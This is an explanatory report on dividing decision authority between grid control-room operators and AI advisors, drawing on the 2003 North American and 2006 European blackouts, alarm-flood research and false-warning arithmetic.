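# How much decision authority grid operators should cede to AI advisors

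## What grid operators decide, and what machines already decide without them

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations to the towns and factories that use it. Grid operators have to watch it around the clock because demand rises and falls, equipment breaks, and a line that carries too much current overheats and disconnects, which pushes its load onto other lines. They work in shifts in a control room and order changes to the grid when something is wrong or soon will be. Their employer is a system operator company, which runs the grid, such as Red Eléctrica in Spain, TenneT in the Netherlands, or PJM in the eastern United States.

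Some of these companies, and laboratories that work with them, are now developing AI advisors. An AI advisor is software that uses machine learning, AI-based search or a language model to propose actions or interpretations to a grid operator. Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding such tools through a programme called the Genesis Mission, partly to support operators in real time. How much these advisors should decide depends in part on how people and machines divide the decisions today.

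### The control-room loop

*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical mid-sized American control room, where a shift supervisor, a lead operator and a second operator work in front of banks of screens and a wall-sized diagram of the network. Unlike the engineers who design and study the grid, American grid operators mostly come from line and substation crews, or from running reactors and power plants on navy ships. They decide from experience, written procedures and conversation with other people. They put reliability ahead of cost and are sceptical of new tools.

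Grid operators know their own area well and their neighbours' areas less well. North America therefore has a second tier of control rooms, which belong to 18 reliability coordinators. Each coordinator has a view of a whole region, and together they oversee some 180 companies that run transmission grids. A coordinator can direct a company to act, and can refuse or delay a planned outage.

Every few seconds, equipment in the field sends in thousands of measurements of voltages, power flows and switch positions. Some of them are wrong. For example, one meter may show 300 megawatts entering a substation while the others show 250 leaving it, which cannot both be right. A program called the state estimator uses all the measurements, including the faulty ones, to compute the most likely current condition of the grid.

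A second program, contingency analysis, starts from that estimate and simulates the failure of each component on a list. For a large region such as the western North American grid, the list can include more than 9,000 failures, and the program simulates them all on each run, typically every five minutes. It labels a failure "harmful" if it would push another component above 100% of its rating or a voltage outside its limits. Sometimes the calculation for a failure reaches no solution. The grid operator must then treat that failure as a possible voltage collapse, and usually phones an engineer to find out whether the danger is real or the model has an error.

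The usual version of the simulation computes only the steady condition after a failure and assumes the grid reaches it without becoming unstable. It generally does not follow a cascade, in which overloaded lines disconnect one after another. It can also miss what other automation would do. For example, a protective scheme may act when voltage stays too low for a set time. If the voltage stays low that long but later settles above the threshold, the simulation shows the scheme doing nothing, although on the real grid it would have acted.

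### The N-1 rule

Grid operators care about failures that have not happened because of the N-1 rule, the requirement that the grid stay within limits after the loss of any single major component. Take two identical parallel lines. Each can carry 1,000 megawatts, and each is carrying 700. Neither is over its limit. But if one trips (disconnects), the other must carry the sum:

700 MW + 700 MW = 1,400 MW, or 140% of the line's limit.

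The second line would then trip too, and its load would move to other lines, which might also trip. So the pair breaks the N-1 rule even though every reading on the screen is within limits. If the power has no other path, the rule limits each of the two lines to half its capacity.

The 70% loadings come from a simulated case in Anderson and colleagues' study, where a third line on the same route is already out of service. If all three lines were identical and working, the same 1,400 megawatts would load each to about 47%, and losing one would raise the other two to 70% without overloading them. But that failure uses up the margin for the next one, and the grid operator's job is to restore it before another line fails. Here that means taking at least 400 megawatts off the route, for instance by increasing generation at the receiving end and reducing it at the sending end.

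An experienced grid operator mentally calculates an overload of 40%. Contingency analysis of the same case gives 34.8%, presumably because some of the power flows along other routes through the network.

### From a warning to a spoken instruction

Between the warning and the remedy, the grid operator develops what human factors researchers call situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. In the example, the operator perceives that one line is out and two others are at 70%, understands that those two depend on each other, and foresees the overload.

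Operators get only part of this from screens. In *Human Factors for Situation Assessment in Power Grid Operations*, Guttromson, Greitzer and colleagues (2007) studied telephone transcripts from the 2003 North American blackout and interviewed experienced staff. Grid operators repeatedly phoned their neighbours, mostly for facts that displays could have shown them, but they also needed to know what their neighbours were considering, had decided and were about to do. Grid measurements don't include these intentions, so state estimators don't contain them, and an AI advisor that works only from those measurements would lack them too.

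Experienced grid operators usually consider one action at a time rather than comparing a list of options. Anderson and colleagues apply a model that the psychologist Gary Klein first developed to describe firefighters. In this model, the expert recognises a familiar pattern, thinks of one plausible action, imagines how it would play out, and moves on to another only if the first falls short. Grid operators can usually predict the direction of an action's effect this way, but its size is much harder to judge when the grid is in an unusual condition, so they then need numerical tools.

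Operators choose a remedial action, a change to remove or prevent a violation of limits. They try the free ones first, such as switching a line or adjusting voltage. If those are not enough, they change generators' output, which costs money because it departs from the cheapest schedule. The last resort is load shedding, deliberately disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the system.

Voltage adjustments work through reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but raises or lowers voltage. Switching in a capacitor supplies reactive power and raises the voltage nearby, while switching in a reactor absorbs it and lowers the voltage. Heavily loaded lines absorb a lot of reactive power, so voltage tends to fall when the grid is under heavy load. Customers may notice only dimmer lamps, but low voltage can be an early sign of collapse.

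Many transformers have adjustable taps that can raise the voltage on one side. Anderson and colleagues warn that using them against low voltage typically worsens the underlying instability and may bring on the collapse, and most US utilities tell their staff not to do it. An AI advisor that scored proposals only by the voltage at one substation could easily recommend using the taps this way.

Once the grid operator has a plan, they test it against the present state of the grid and other possible failures, then submit it to the reliability coordinator for approval. The operator can control some equipment from the desk. For the rest, they give instructions to a field crew or another control centre, often by telephone. The listener repeats the instruction, and the operator confirms that they repeated it correctly.

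Operators do all this under deadlines. The current North American rule is *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6), a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. Coyne's *Standards Update* (2026) lists the standards due to take effect up to late 2029 and includes no successor to it. The strictest deadline applies to limits whose violation could lead to instability, uncontrolled separation of the grid or cascading outages. A company may not exceed such a limit for longer than the maximum time set for that limit, which by definition is never more than 30 minutes (PS-Wiki, *Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit*).

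The rules allow at most 30 minutes to get back inside a critical limit, and Anderson and colleagues give 15 minutes as the usual figure. With 15 minutes, a grid operator who learns of a breach only from the next five-minute study may have ten left to diagnose it, find a remedy, test it, get approval and make the calls. For less dangerous limits, the standard requires the company to start its plan for removing the violation but doesn't specify a number of minutes.

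### Who acts on which timescale

Machines do nearly all the grid control work on timescales shorter than minutes. Anderson and colleagues write that human operators perform most control actions and that automation plays a small part, which is a fair account of the work that takes minutes.

| Timescale | Who or what acts | What happens | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Protection relays | A relay disconnects a faulty line, transformer or generator | Engineers choose the settings beforehand |
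| Fractions of a second to seconds | Remedial action schemes and automatic load shedding | A scheme takes a fixed action, such as tripping a generator; load shedding disconnects blocks of customers when frequency or voltage falls too far | Engineers design the response beforehand; grid operators monitor whether the schemes are in service |
| Seconds to minutes | Automatic generation control | Software raises and lowers the output of generators to hold the grid's frequency steady | Engineers configure it; grid operators supervise it |
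| Minutes | Grid operators | They switch lines and voltage equipment, move generation, or order load shedding | They judge the situation and give the order |
| Hours to days | Planners | They schedule generation, study the next day's risks, review outages and write procedures | They decide, with the help of simulations |

A relay that detects a fault on a line acts without human approval, because the damage would be done before a person could read the alarm. A remedial action scheme, which is pre-programmed automation that takes a fixed action when set conditions occur, also acts without approval. Unlike these two, automatic generation control works continuously, adjusting what generators produce to regulate frequency, according to IEEE's *Transmission Operation*. How quickly a decision must be made largely determines whether a person or a machine makes it, and sometimes people have no time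 to act at all, as in the last seconds of the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

People make the decisions in the fast rows of the table in advance. Someone chose the relay's settings, and according to Coyne's summary of the NERC standard on remedial action schemes, the reliability coordinator approves each new or modified scheme. The row marked "minutes" is similar. For the most dangerous violations, engineers study the problem offline and write a procedure that the grid operator then carries out as fast as possible. Much of the judgement in such a case comes from those engineers, who may be off duty when the procedure is used.

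Authority over the grid is already divided between people and machines, and among people at different desks. The arrival of AI doesn't require revisiting which decisions are left to relays. The open question is who should make the decisions that now need a grid operator's judgement. These decisions take minutes, nobody has written an adequate fixed rule for them in advance, and a fast, capable program might make them sooner than a person can.

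### Advice and authority

Decision authority is the right to turn a proposal into an action on the grid, or to stop one. Under NERC's standard, a power station that receives an operating instruction from the company running its grid must comply unless it physically cannot or compliance would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. It may not refuse because it thinks the instruction is unwise. Advice from a colleague or from software is not binding, but once a grid operator accepts an AI advisor's proposal and telephones it through, the power station has to act on it. The grid operator is the last person with the authority to reject the proposal because it is bad for the grid, unless the plan also goes to the reliability coordinator for review.

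Organisations that run or study grids have so far described AI as an adviser. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning as a source of real-time insights and recommendations for its operators. In *Digital Twin + AI*, Choi, Jain and Zhang (2024) describe the control room's work as a chain in which recommendation and action are separate steps. They want AI to contribute to the recommendation, and they state that the "Final Decision Belongs to Operator, Not AI". In October 2026, PJM's chief strategy officer ruled out autonomous operation of the grid and called the operator's discretion "more important than ever" (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*).

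These are statements of intent from people who had little control-room use of AI to report. In 2024, Anderson and colleagues found that few, if any, machine-learning tools for contingency analysis had reached utility control rooms, because the grid's layout keeps changing, which makes valid training difficult. The one tool Khan describes as already in use at PJM helps office staff review applications to connect new power plants, and is not used for real-time grid operation.

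Researchers rank the arrangements between advice and full automation as levels of automation, and a company could choose different levels for different actions. For example, it might let software switch capacitors on its own but have a person give every order to disconnect customers.

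## How alarms fail: silence, floods and filters

Grid operators can use their authority only on problems they know about, and they learn of most problems from alarms. An alarm is a message that a device has changed state, such as a circuit breaker opening, or that a measurement has passed a limit. Nobody can watch thousands of readings at once, so operators wait for an alarm and then look closer. This fails when alarms arrive faster than anyone can read them, or when they stop and nobody notices. In Ohio on 14 August 2003, alarms stopped unnoticed less than two hours before a blackout hit an area of North America with about 50 million people.

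### The afternoon of 14 August 2003

The blackout started on the grid that FirstEnergy operated in northern Ohio. FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator was the Midwest ISO (MISO). The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon from computer records, interviews and recorded phone calls.

MISO lost its overview of the grid first. At about 12:15 its state estimator produced a result with too large an error, because a line had gone out of service and the model still showed it working. An analyst corrected this and had a good result by 13:00. While troubleshooting, he had switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before he went to lunch.

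MISO staff discovered the mistake at about 14:40, but by then another line, in southern Ohio, had tripped. The model did not reflect the outage, so the state estimator failed again. At 15:09 an engineer told a MISO operator that this line seemed to be the problem. The operator replied, wrongly, that it was in service, and another 20 minutes passed before a call to PJM confirmed that the line was out. The state estimator, and the contingency analysis that depends on it, did not return to normal automatic operation until 16:04.

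At 13:31, a large generating unit near Cleveland had shut down, and FirstEnergy had to bring in more power over its lines. The grid still met the N-1 rule, but only narrowly.

FirstEnergy's last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled on a single event, and new data piled up behind it. At 14:41 the server that ran it failed. Its programs, including the stalled one, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed at 14:54. The servers paged the company's computer staff, who restarted the main one at 15:08. Their diagnostics showed every process running, so they thought they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen. They had not told the control room about the trouble, and they did not ask whether alarms were coming in.

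Between 15:05 and 15:42 FirstEnergy lost three of the 345-kilovolt lines that supplied the Cleveland area. None was above its emergency rating. Each touched a tree that had grown too tall beneath it:

| Time | Line | Load when it tripped, as a share of its emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding-Chamberlin | 44% |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna-Juniper | 88% |
| 15:41:35 | Star-South Canton | 93% |

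The grid violated the N-1 rule from the first of these trips onward, and FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to correct this, but nobody in its control room knew. MISO's computers received the signal that breakers had opened, but they displayed it as a change of breaker status, and an operator had to look up which line the breaker belonged to. MISO's operators missed the signal and didn't learn of the Harding-Chamberlin trip until that evening, when they went through the breaker log.

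### The phone calls

American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring company with better information, rang FirstEnergy at 14:32 to ask about the Star-South Canton line, which had briefly tripped and reconnected five minutes before. FirstEnergy had no alarm for it. AEP called again at 15:19, having confirmed the trip from the relay at its end of the line, and the FirstEnergy operator answered that he had received no alarms and saw no problem.

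Around 15:35 a power plant, another FirstEnergy control centre and the Perry nuclear plant all reported electrical disturbances. A minute later MISO called about a possible overload. FirstEnergy's operators now suspected that something was wrong, but one of them put it down to "somebody else's problem". At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm, another told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick." According to the Task Force, this is the first evidence that anyone in the control room had recognised the computer failure.

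The callers weren't always right. At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported seeing a line hit a tree but named the wrong line. FirstEnergy's screens showed power still flowing on the line the crew named, which added to the confusion.

The lower-voltage lines around Akron and Cleveland were now carrying power from the three lost lines, and at 15:39 they began to sag and trip as well. At 15:56 PJM phoned FirstEnergy to say it thought Sammis-Star, another 345-kilovolt line, was over its emergency limit. FirstEnergy could not confirm this. Sammis-Star tripped at 16:05:57, which cut the 345-kilovolt path from eastern Ohio into the north of the state, and the failure spread through the north-eastern grid within about six minutes.

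### What load shedding could have done

The Task Force's investigators concluded that load shedding around Cleveland and Akron could have averted the blackout. They simulated the grid just before the Sammis-Star line tripped, when the line was carrying 120% of its rating. In the simulation, disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of customers in the area reduced the line's load to 101% and restored acceptable voltage. The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts, about 40 times as much.

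Acting earlier would have required shedding less load. In the same simulations, shedding 500 to 1,000 megawatts before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis-Star line in service, though it might not have saved the Star-South Canton line, which was already touching a tree.

It is less clear that anyone could have disconnected customers in time. The companies involved began to realise how serious the problem was at around 15:46, and the Task Force thought that even a large disconnection might have been too late by then. FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding for overloaded lines. It could disconnect few customers from the control room, and for most it had to send staff out to the switches. It would have been a lot to ask an operator to black out part of a city while the screens showed nothing wrong and without a clear promise of legal protection.

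### Why operators took silence for health

An alarm system reports exceptions, so a healthy grid produces few messages, which looks much the same on screen as the absence of messages when the alarm system has failed. FirstEnergy's operators trusted the lack of alarms and dismissed accurate reports from callers, an example of what researchers call automation bias.

The operators did have some reason to be suspicious. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, its final report from July 2004, notes that they would normally have expected scores of routine alarms in the 90 minutes when none arrived. If "scores" means 40 and alarms arrive at random, the average is 4.4 every ten minutes, and the chance of getting none is about 1% over ten minutes and roughly 1 in 7,000 over 20. Real alarms come in clusters, so long gaps are more common than this, but a simple timer could still have flagged the silence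 well before the first line tripped at 15:05.

One FirstEnergy employee with experience as an operator told the Task Force's investigators that alarm failures were not unusual. Even so, the company had nothing to warn its operators when alarms failed.

Most of the control system was still working. It kept collecting accurate measurements from FirstEnergy's grid and sending them to MISO and AEP, and FirstEnergy's operators could have called up the same data if they had known to look. An AI advisor that read the breaker positions directly could therefore have flagged the Harding-Chamberlin trip, while one that read only the alarm list would have had nothing to report after 14:14.

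### Whose failure it was

The alarm failed and the operators erred that afternoon, but neither fact explains the cause well. NERC's investigators wrote that the causes were earlier decisions, and failures to act, by people and organisations, not "inanimate events" such as a failed alarm processor or a tree touching a line. Nothing monitored FirstEnergy's alarm system. The company had no procedure for computer staff to tell operators about a failure, no overview display to fall back on, and no contingency analysis running at regular intervals. It had also let trees grow near its lines. MISO was monitoring the grid in real time using line-outage data that nobody was required to keep up to date.

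An interim report had blamed a blackout on human error in two control centres. *Electrical Blackouts* (2004), by the engineer Granger Morgan and four colleagues in *Issues in Science and Technology*, objected that operators in about 140 American control centres were working with sparse data, uneven tools and little practice on realistic simulators. It argued that firing a few of them would do little to prevent the next blackout. It recommended that the industry follow air traffic control, which assumes that people will make mistakes and builds in checks to limit the harm.

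NERC still called the operators "complicit" because they failed to notice that the alarms had stopped. The Task Force called poor information sharing among FirstEnergy's operators the most critical factor in the delay in putting the clues together, but NERC judged that better communication inside the control room would not have prevented the blackout.

Still, the objection is right that most of the useful decisions had to be made earlier. By 15:05 it was too late for the operators on shift to install an alarm monitor or cut down trees. The same will be true of AI tools. The people who buy a tool, connect it to data and decide how its failures become visible will determine much of what operators can do in an emergency.

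### Too many alarms

More often, control room operators complain of too many alarms. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than a person can read and act on them. A guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) uses a working threshold of more than ten alarms in ten minutes for the start of a flood, and fewer than five in ten minutes for its end.

The best-known alarm benchmarks come from two documents written for industrial plants. Under ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, an average of one alarm every ten minutes is very likely acceptable and two is the most an operator can manage, according to an article reprinted by Emerson, which makes control systems. EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British-based association of equipment users, now in its fourth edition as *Alarm Systems* (2024). A paper from ABB, another manufacturer, gives the guide's targets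 as less than one alarm per ten minutes in steady running and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Plants that follow these documents typically aim to spend less than 1% of their time in flood and take action if it exceeds 5%, according to another Emerson article.

These rates are for one person, and an eye-tracking study helps explain why they are so low. Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, recorded two operators during training at the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the power system in eastern Australia. One operator took two and a half minutes to investigate an alarm, and began by checking four applications. At that speed a person can investigate four alarms in ten minutes. However, many alarms need only a glance, and two people in a training room are a very small sample.

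Counts from grid control rooms are much higher, though they are hard to compare with the benchmarks. *Control Room of the Future* (Kelly, 2024), an earlier report from the same research programme, gives a total of 8.8 million alarm records at AEMO over two months in 2023, an average of about 1,000 every ten minutes. Most were messages about communications and computer systems rather than true alarms, and AEMO's software hides many records before operators see them. The total counts records before this filtering and covers ordinary days as well as disturbances. The filters would have to remove 99.8% of the records to leave a single operator with two alarms every ten minutes.

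*Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a set of slides by Kroposki from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, puts the alarm rate in bad conditions at 1,000 an hour. That would be about 17 times the flood threshold, but the slides don't tie the figure to a particular storm or control room, so it is better read as a rough indication than as a measurement.

The pressure is likely to grow. The Australian grid company Transgrid reports that the number of generator operators dealing with its control centre more than quadrupled between 2015 and 2024, and it expects more data and work as the network grows further.

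The number of alarms is also an unreliable sign of danger. Kelly's team searched AEMO's records for spikes in the number of alarms and found that some major incidents had produced no large spike. One was a June 2023 event that AEMO classed as "non-credible", meaning a failure too unlikely to plan for in normal operation. Software that detects only large spikes would have missed it.

### How software thins out a flood

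The simplest filters are fixed rules that hide low-priority messages, merge duplicates and silence "chattering" alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly because a reading hovers near its limit. An engineer can read such a rule and predict what it will hide.

Machine learning can group alarms that belong to the same incident. Kelly's team built a prototype at AEMO that works as follows:

1. Software applies the control room's existing filters, so that the data match what operators see.
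2. Operators look back at incidents recorded in their logs and label the alarms that belonged to each one. The software also labels alarms from the same substations within 30 minutes either side.
3. A small neural network learns to predict from an alarm's location, category, priority, equipment and status whether it is part of an incident.
4. The tool then compares new alarms with the archive to find similar past incidents.

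The network classified about 93% of its test alarms correctly. But the test had only 82 alarms, and 66 of them belonged to no incident, so a program that answered "no incident" every time would have scored 80%. The accuracy figure also doesn't show how many of the network's roughly six errors were false alarms and how many were missed incident alarms. If all six were misses, the network overlooked more than a third of the 16 incident alarms. The prototype was running on real AEMO data in 2024, but not in live operation.

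Root-cause ranking goes a step further and tries to identify the one fault behind a burst of alarms. The most informative recent measurements come from telephone and data networks, where one failure can also set off alarms on many devices. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Every Alarm Has a Cause*, simulated faults on maps of real networks, so they knew the true cause of each one. They then had several methods name the faulty device in 40 test incidents:

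| Method | Correct first choice, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Pick the device with the earliest critical alarm | 26 |
| Language model that could also query the network map | 25 |
| Language model with the alarms and network information supplied | 24 |
| The researchers' own statistical method, based on timing | 23 |

The language model brought no clear gain over the simple one-line rule, but the differences in the table, only one to three incidents, are too small to show that the rule is better. The rule may also do worse in practice, because the researchers found that their simulator marked the true cause as "critical" too reliably.

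The clearest result concerned sites that lost power. A site without power can't send an alarm, so all the alarms come from its neighbours. Methods that ranked only the devices with alarms were right in none or almost none of these cases. Two methods that used the network map to look for a silent device behind the alarms were right in 100% and 83% of them. Grid operators face the same problem when a substation loses its communications link, and a tool that only sorts the alarm list will tend to direct them to the wrong place.

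Newer tools use language models to summarise an alarm flood and suggest responses. The National Laboratory of the Rockies is developing one such tool, SEA-IT. In an example from Kroposki's slides, it reports that many lines are down and measurements have stopped arriving, then prompts the operator to approve or reject restarting the data link. It then offers to rerun the power-flow calculation and adjust generation. The tool runs on the control centre's own computers because the laboratory interprets the security rules as barring cloud services. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), a set of slides from the same laboratory, lists remaining obstacles, including extreme events missing from the AI's training data and a shortage of data, which companies keep confidential. Neither set of slides includes measured results.

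Some companies are still preparing to use AI to process alarms. Transgrid described its alarm project in 2025 as a way to cut the number of alarms and structure its data for "future intelligent alarm processing solutions". The evidence that AI makes alarm floods safer for grid operators is thin, consisting of a small offline test on a grid and some careful simulations of another kind of network.

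### The decisions inside a filter

Using an alarm filter cedes some decision authority, even though companies usually present it as a display aid and the operator keeps the right to act or refuse. Operators can't question, refuse or act on something that never reaches them, so a hidden alarm gets no response unless someone happens to look for it.

Operators complain when a filter shows them alarms that don't matter, but not when it hides one that does, because they never see it. The filter then appears to be working well. A company that judged its filter by operator satisfaction or the drop in alarm counts could keep hiding more alarms without learning that some of them mattered.

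Training can build this error into an AI tool. Kelly's prototype learned only from alarms that had passed the existing filters, so it could not learn if one of them was hiding something important. Its labels came mainly from incidents that operators had noticed and logged, so an incident nobody noticed would count as normal operation. These choices were sensible for a first version meant to match what operators experience. But if FirstEnergy had trained such a tool on its operators' logs from 2003, without the findings of the later investigation, the training data would have marked the Harding-Chamberlin alarms as ones to ignore.

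### Rare events and false warnings

Even a very accurate detector will give mostly false warnings if what it looks for is rare enough. In an illustrative example, a detector checks the grid every five minutes, or 100,000 times in a little under a year, and a real emergency is under way in 100 of those checks. The detector has 99% sensitivity, meaning it warns in 99% of real emergencies, and a 1% false-alarm rate, meaning it also warns in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong.

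| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No emergency | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

The share of warnings that are true is 99 / 1,098, or about 9%. Ten out of eleven are false. If only 10 of the 100,000 checks fall in an emergency, the share drops to about 1%. In general, if p is the share of checks with a real emergency, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then

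share of warnings that are true = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)).

With 100 emergencies, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% for half the warnings to be true. Raising sensitivity from 99% to 100% would help little, because it would add only one true warning.

A detector like this could still be worth having, because an operator may be glad to check about three warnings a day to catch 99 emergencies out of 100. It would be a poor basis for letting software disconnect customers without asking an operator, because the software would make ten wrong disconnections for every correct one.

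The example also shows why accuracy in a test can be misleading. About 20% of the alarms in the AEMO test belonged to an incident. That share would probably be far lower in a live stream, so at the same error rates a much larger proportion of the warnings would be false.

The right-hand column is relevant to what happened in 2003. When this detector gives no warning, it is correct 98,901 times out of 98,902. People who learn from experience that silence means safety are right as long as the detector is running, but the table doesn't cover days when it isn't.

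### Safeguards

A heartbeat signal detects silent failures. At regular intervals, software sends a test message through the alarm system, and a separate program sounds a warning if the message doesn't come out at the other end. The message has to travel the whole route because checking the server alone can miss the failure. FirstEnergy's computer staff found the server and its processes running, but no alarms were getting through. NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)* now covers part of this problem in North America by requiring every reliability coordinator to have a monitor that notifies its operators when the alarm processor fails.

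An AI filter needs a more demanding test than a check that it is running, because it can run normally and still hide alarms that operators need. A company could occasionally feed it a recorded emergency and check that the important alarms reach the screen. The people on shift would clearly see that it was a test, but the data sent to the software would not be marked as one.

Operators also need a display that doesn't depend on the alarm system. Many control rooms have a wall map that shows which lines are in service, but FirstEnergy's had none. The display should have its own data feed. It should also show clearly how old its data are, as Morgan's group asked. When FirstEnergy's servers failed, the paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines at the last valid value, and there is no sign that anyone noticed. A few charts with a direct feed kept working all afternoon, but they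 mostly showed the grid's frequency, which was little help in finding a lost line.

Finally, a filter should let operators see the full alarm list so they can check a summary that looks wrong. Emerson says its *Ovation Alarm Insight Agent*, a commercial AI tool for industrial control systems, adds summaries and guidance to the existing alarms without changing how they appear. During an alarm flood, though, few operators will have time to read the full list.

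Someone off shift should therefore review what the filter hid. A random sample would help, but it can miss rare mistakes. If engineers check 1,000 hidden alarms and find none that mattered, the true rate of mistakes could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 26,000 alarms in a stream of 8.8 million records. They would probably learn more by reading everything the filter hid in the half hour before each known disturbance.

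## Deciding in minutes, and events that last seconds

Once grid operators know about a problem, they have to choose a response and carry it out before the next component fails. An AI advisor that saves a few minutes is valuable when they have half an hour, but may be useless when they have less than a minute.

### How experienced operators decide fast

Anderson and colleagues applied Gary Klein's model of expert decisions, called recognition-primed decision making, to control rooms. *Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations* (Greitzer and Podmore, 2008), a study from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), develops the model in more detail for grid operators.

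In their version, the operator picks up cues, such as a voltage that keeps rising slowly after someone has switched in a line. The operator recognises a familiar pattern in the cues and uses it to form a story about what is going on. That story brings to mind an action script, a practised sequence of steps, which the operator then tests mentally.

That mental test depends on rough ideas of how the grid behaves. One that Greitzer and Podmore list is that a long line live at one end and open at the other has a higher voltage at the open end than at the source. Another is to picture voltage as the roof of a tent, which a blimp pulls up and a weight pulls down. Operators can use these ideas to judge the direction of a change quickly, without arithmetic.

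Experience also affects how much a person can take in. Experts at work rarely run into the limit of about seven items that psychologists often quote for short-term memory, because they group many readings into one meaningful chunk. A novice may see a dozen separate voltages where an experienced operator sees one region with too little load.

The PNNL team tried out the framework on transcripts of operators talking to one another while they restored a realistic simulated grid after an outage. By sorting what the operators said, the team could map whether an operator, at each point in the exercise, had only noticed a fact, had understood it, or was foreseeing what came next. Greitzer, Podmore and colleagues (2010) proposed the method in *Naturalistic Decision Making for Power System Operators* as a way to speed up training.

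So the simulator work supports recognition-primed decision making as a description of what operators do. It is weaker evidence that their first idea is usually right. Showing that would require counting good and bad first ideas over many emergencies.

Greitzer and Podmore also think software should help operators see which data matter, because operators need that more often than they need more data. More data would be the remedy if poor situation awareness came only from limits on attention and memory. They add that a missed reading may look like an obvious failure only to people who already know how the event ended. An AI advisor built on this view would point out the two or three readings that don't fit the operator's current understanding of the event, instead of adding another screen.

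Recognition relies on the grid behaving as it did before, which is a weakness. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in the United States, argues that operators learned their jobs on grids full of large spinning generators, which tended to give several early signs before they failed. Grids with a lot of solar and wind power connect much of their generation through electronics, and can fail with much less warning. EPRI wants training updated to reflect this change, and bigger safety margins until it is. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish utilities that own power stations, paid for the review, which is a reason for caution about its criticism of the grid company.

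### What poor awareness costs

Panteli, Crossley and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the impact of insufficient situation awareness on power system operation*, tried to connect operators' awareness with the chance of a blackout. They used a Markov model, which lists the states a system can be in and the probability of moving from each to the others. Their model accounts for how aware the operators are and whether the computers and communications that inform them are working. They illustrated it on a standard 24-node test grid.

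In a model like this, a computer fault can raise the risk of a blackout without damaging any lines, because it makes operators act late or make mistakes. FirstEnergy's frozen alarms had that effect in 2003. Such a model is hard to supply with data because, although engineers have long records of how often lines fail, nobody keeps comparable records of how often operators lose track of what is happening.

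A much simpler calculation shows why delay matters. Suppose a grid has lost one line and the next failure arrives at random, after 120 minutes on average. If the operators need t minutes to restore the safety margin, the chance that the second failure comes first is

1 − e^(−t/120).

The risk is 8% when operators understand the situation and need 10 minutes, and 28% when they misread it and need 40 minutes. If they misread one case in ten, the average risk is about 10%, and more than a quarter of it comes from the misread cases.

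These numbers are invented, and the formula treats failures as independent. But in a cascade, each failure puts more stress on the rest of the grid and brings the next one closer, so a delay does more harm than the formula implies.

### The time budget

The steps between a disturbance and a remedy have to fit into the time available:

detection + diagnosis + choice + approval + execution < time until the next failure.

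Suppose an operator has the usual 15 minutes. Detection takes five because the problem doesn't show up until the next contingency analysis. Diagnosis takes four, choosing a remedy three, approval one and execution two, which uses all 15. An AI advisor that diagnoses the problem and proposes a remedy within seconds cuts the total to about eight. But the operator also has to check the proposal, and if that takes four minutes, the total rises to 12.

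An advisor shortens only some of the steps, so it can't make a plan fast enough if detection, approval and execution alone take too long. The time it saves also depends partly on how quickly a person can judge whether the advice is good, as well as on how quickly the software produces it.

One slow step can also use up all the available time. In 2003, detection took up all 26 minutes between FirstEnergy's first and second line trips.

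The operator never knows how much time is left to act. A line above its limit may hold for an hour or sag into a tree in two minutes. Operators therefore have to guess how much checking they have time for, and they can guess too high or too low.

### 4 November 2006: two minutes without a simulation

In 2006, German operators acted quickly when a short check would have served them better. The account and figures here come from the final report of UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid companies.

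E.ON Netz, which ran part of the grid in northern Germany, had switched off a double line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass beneath it. The power moved to other lines, including one from E.ON's substation at Landesbergen to neighbouring company RWE's substation at Wehrendorf.

Shortly after 22:05, the current on that line passed 1,795 amperes, RWE's warning value. At 22:08 RWE phoned E.ON and asked for urgent action. E.ON's operators decided to join two busbars at Landesbergen. Busbars are the conductors inside a substation that the lines connect to, so joining two of them changes the routes power can take. From experience, the operators expected the current to fall by about 80 amperes. They made the connection at 22:10 without first running a power-flow calculation.

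The investigators later calculated that the current had instead risen by 67 amperes. The line tripped within seconds, others followed, and in less than half a minute the European grid had split into three parts. More than 15 million households lost power.

The operators considered one plausible action and quickly tested it in their heads, which is how recognition-primed decision making normally works. They misjudged whether the current would rise or fall, and the actual current differed from what they expected by 147 amperes. That was only about 8% of the warning value, but the line had no margin for it.

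A fast simulation could have helped here. Given an up-to-date estimate of the grid's condition, a computer can calculate within seconds how joining two busbars would affect the grid, without machine learning. The operators also had a little more time than they thought. The line was over a warning value but stayed in service until their own action caused it to trip.

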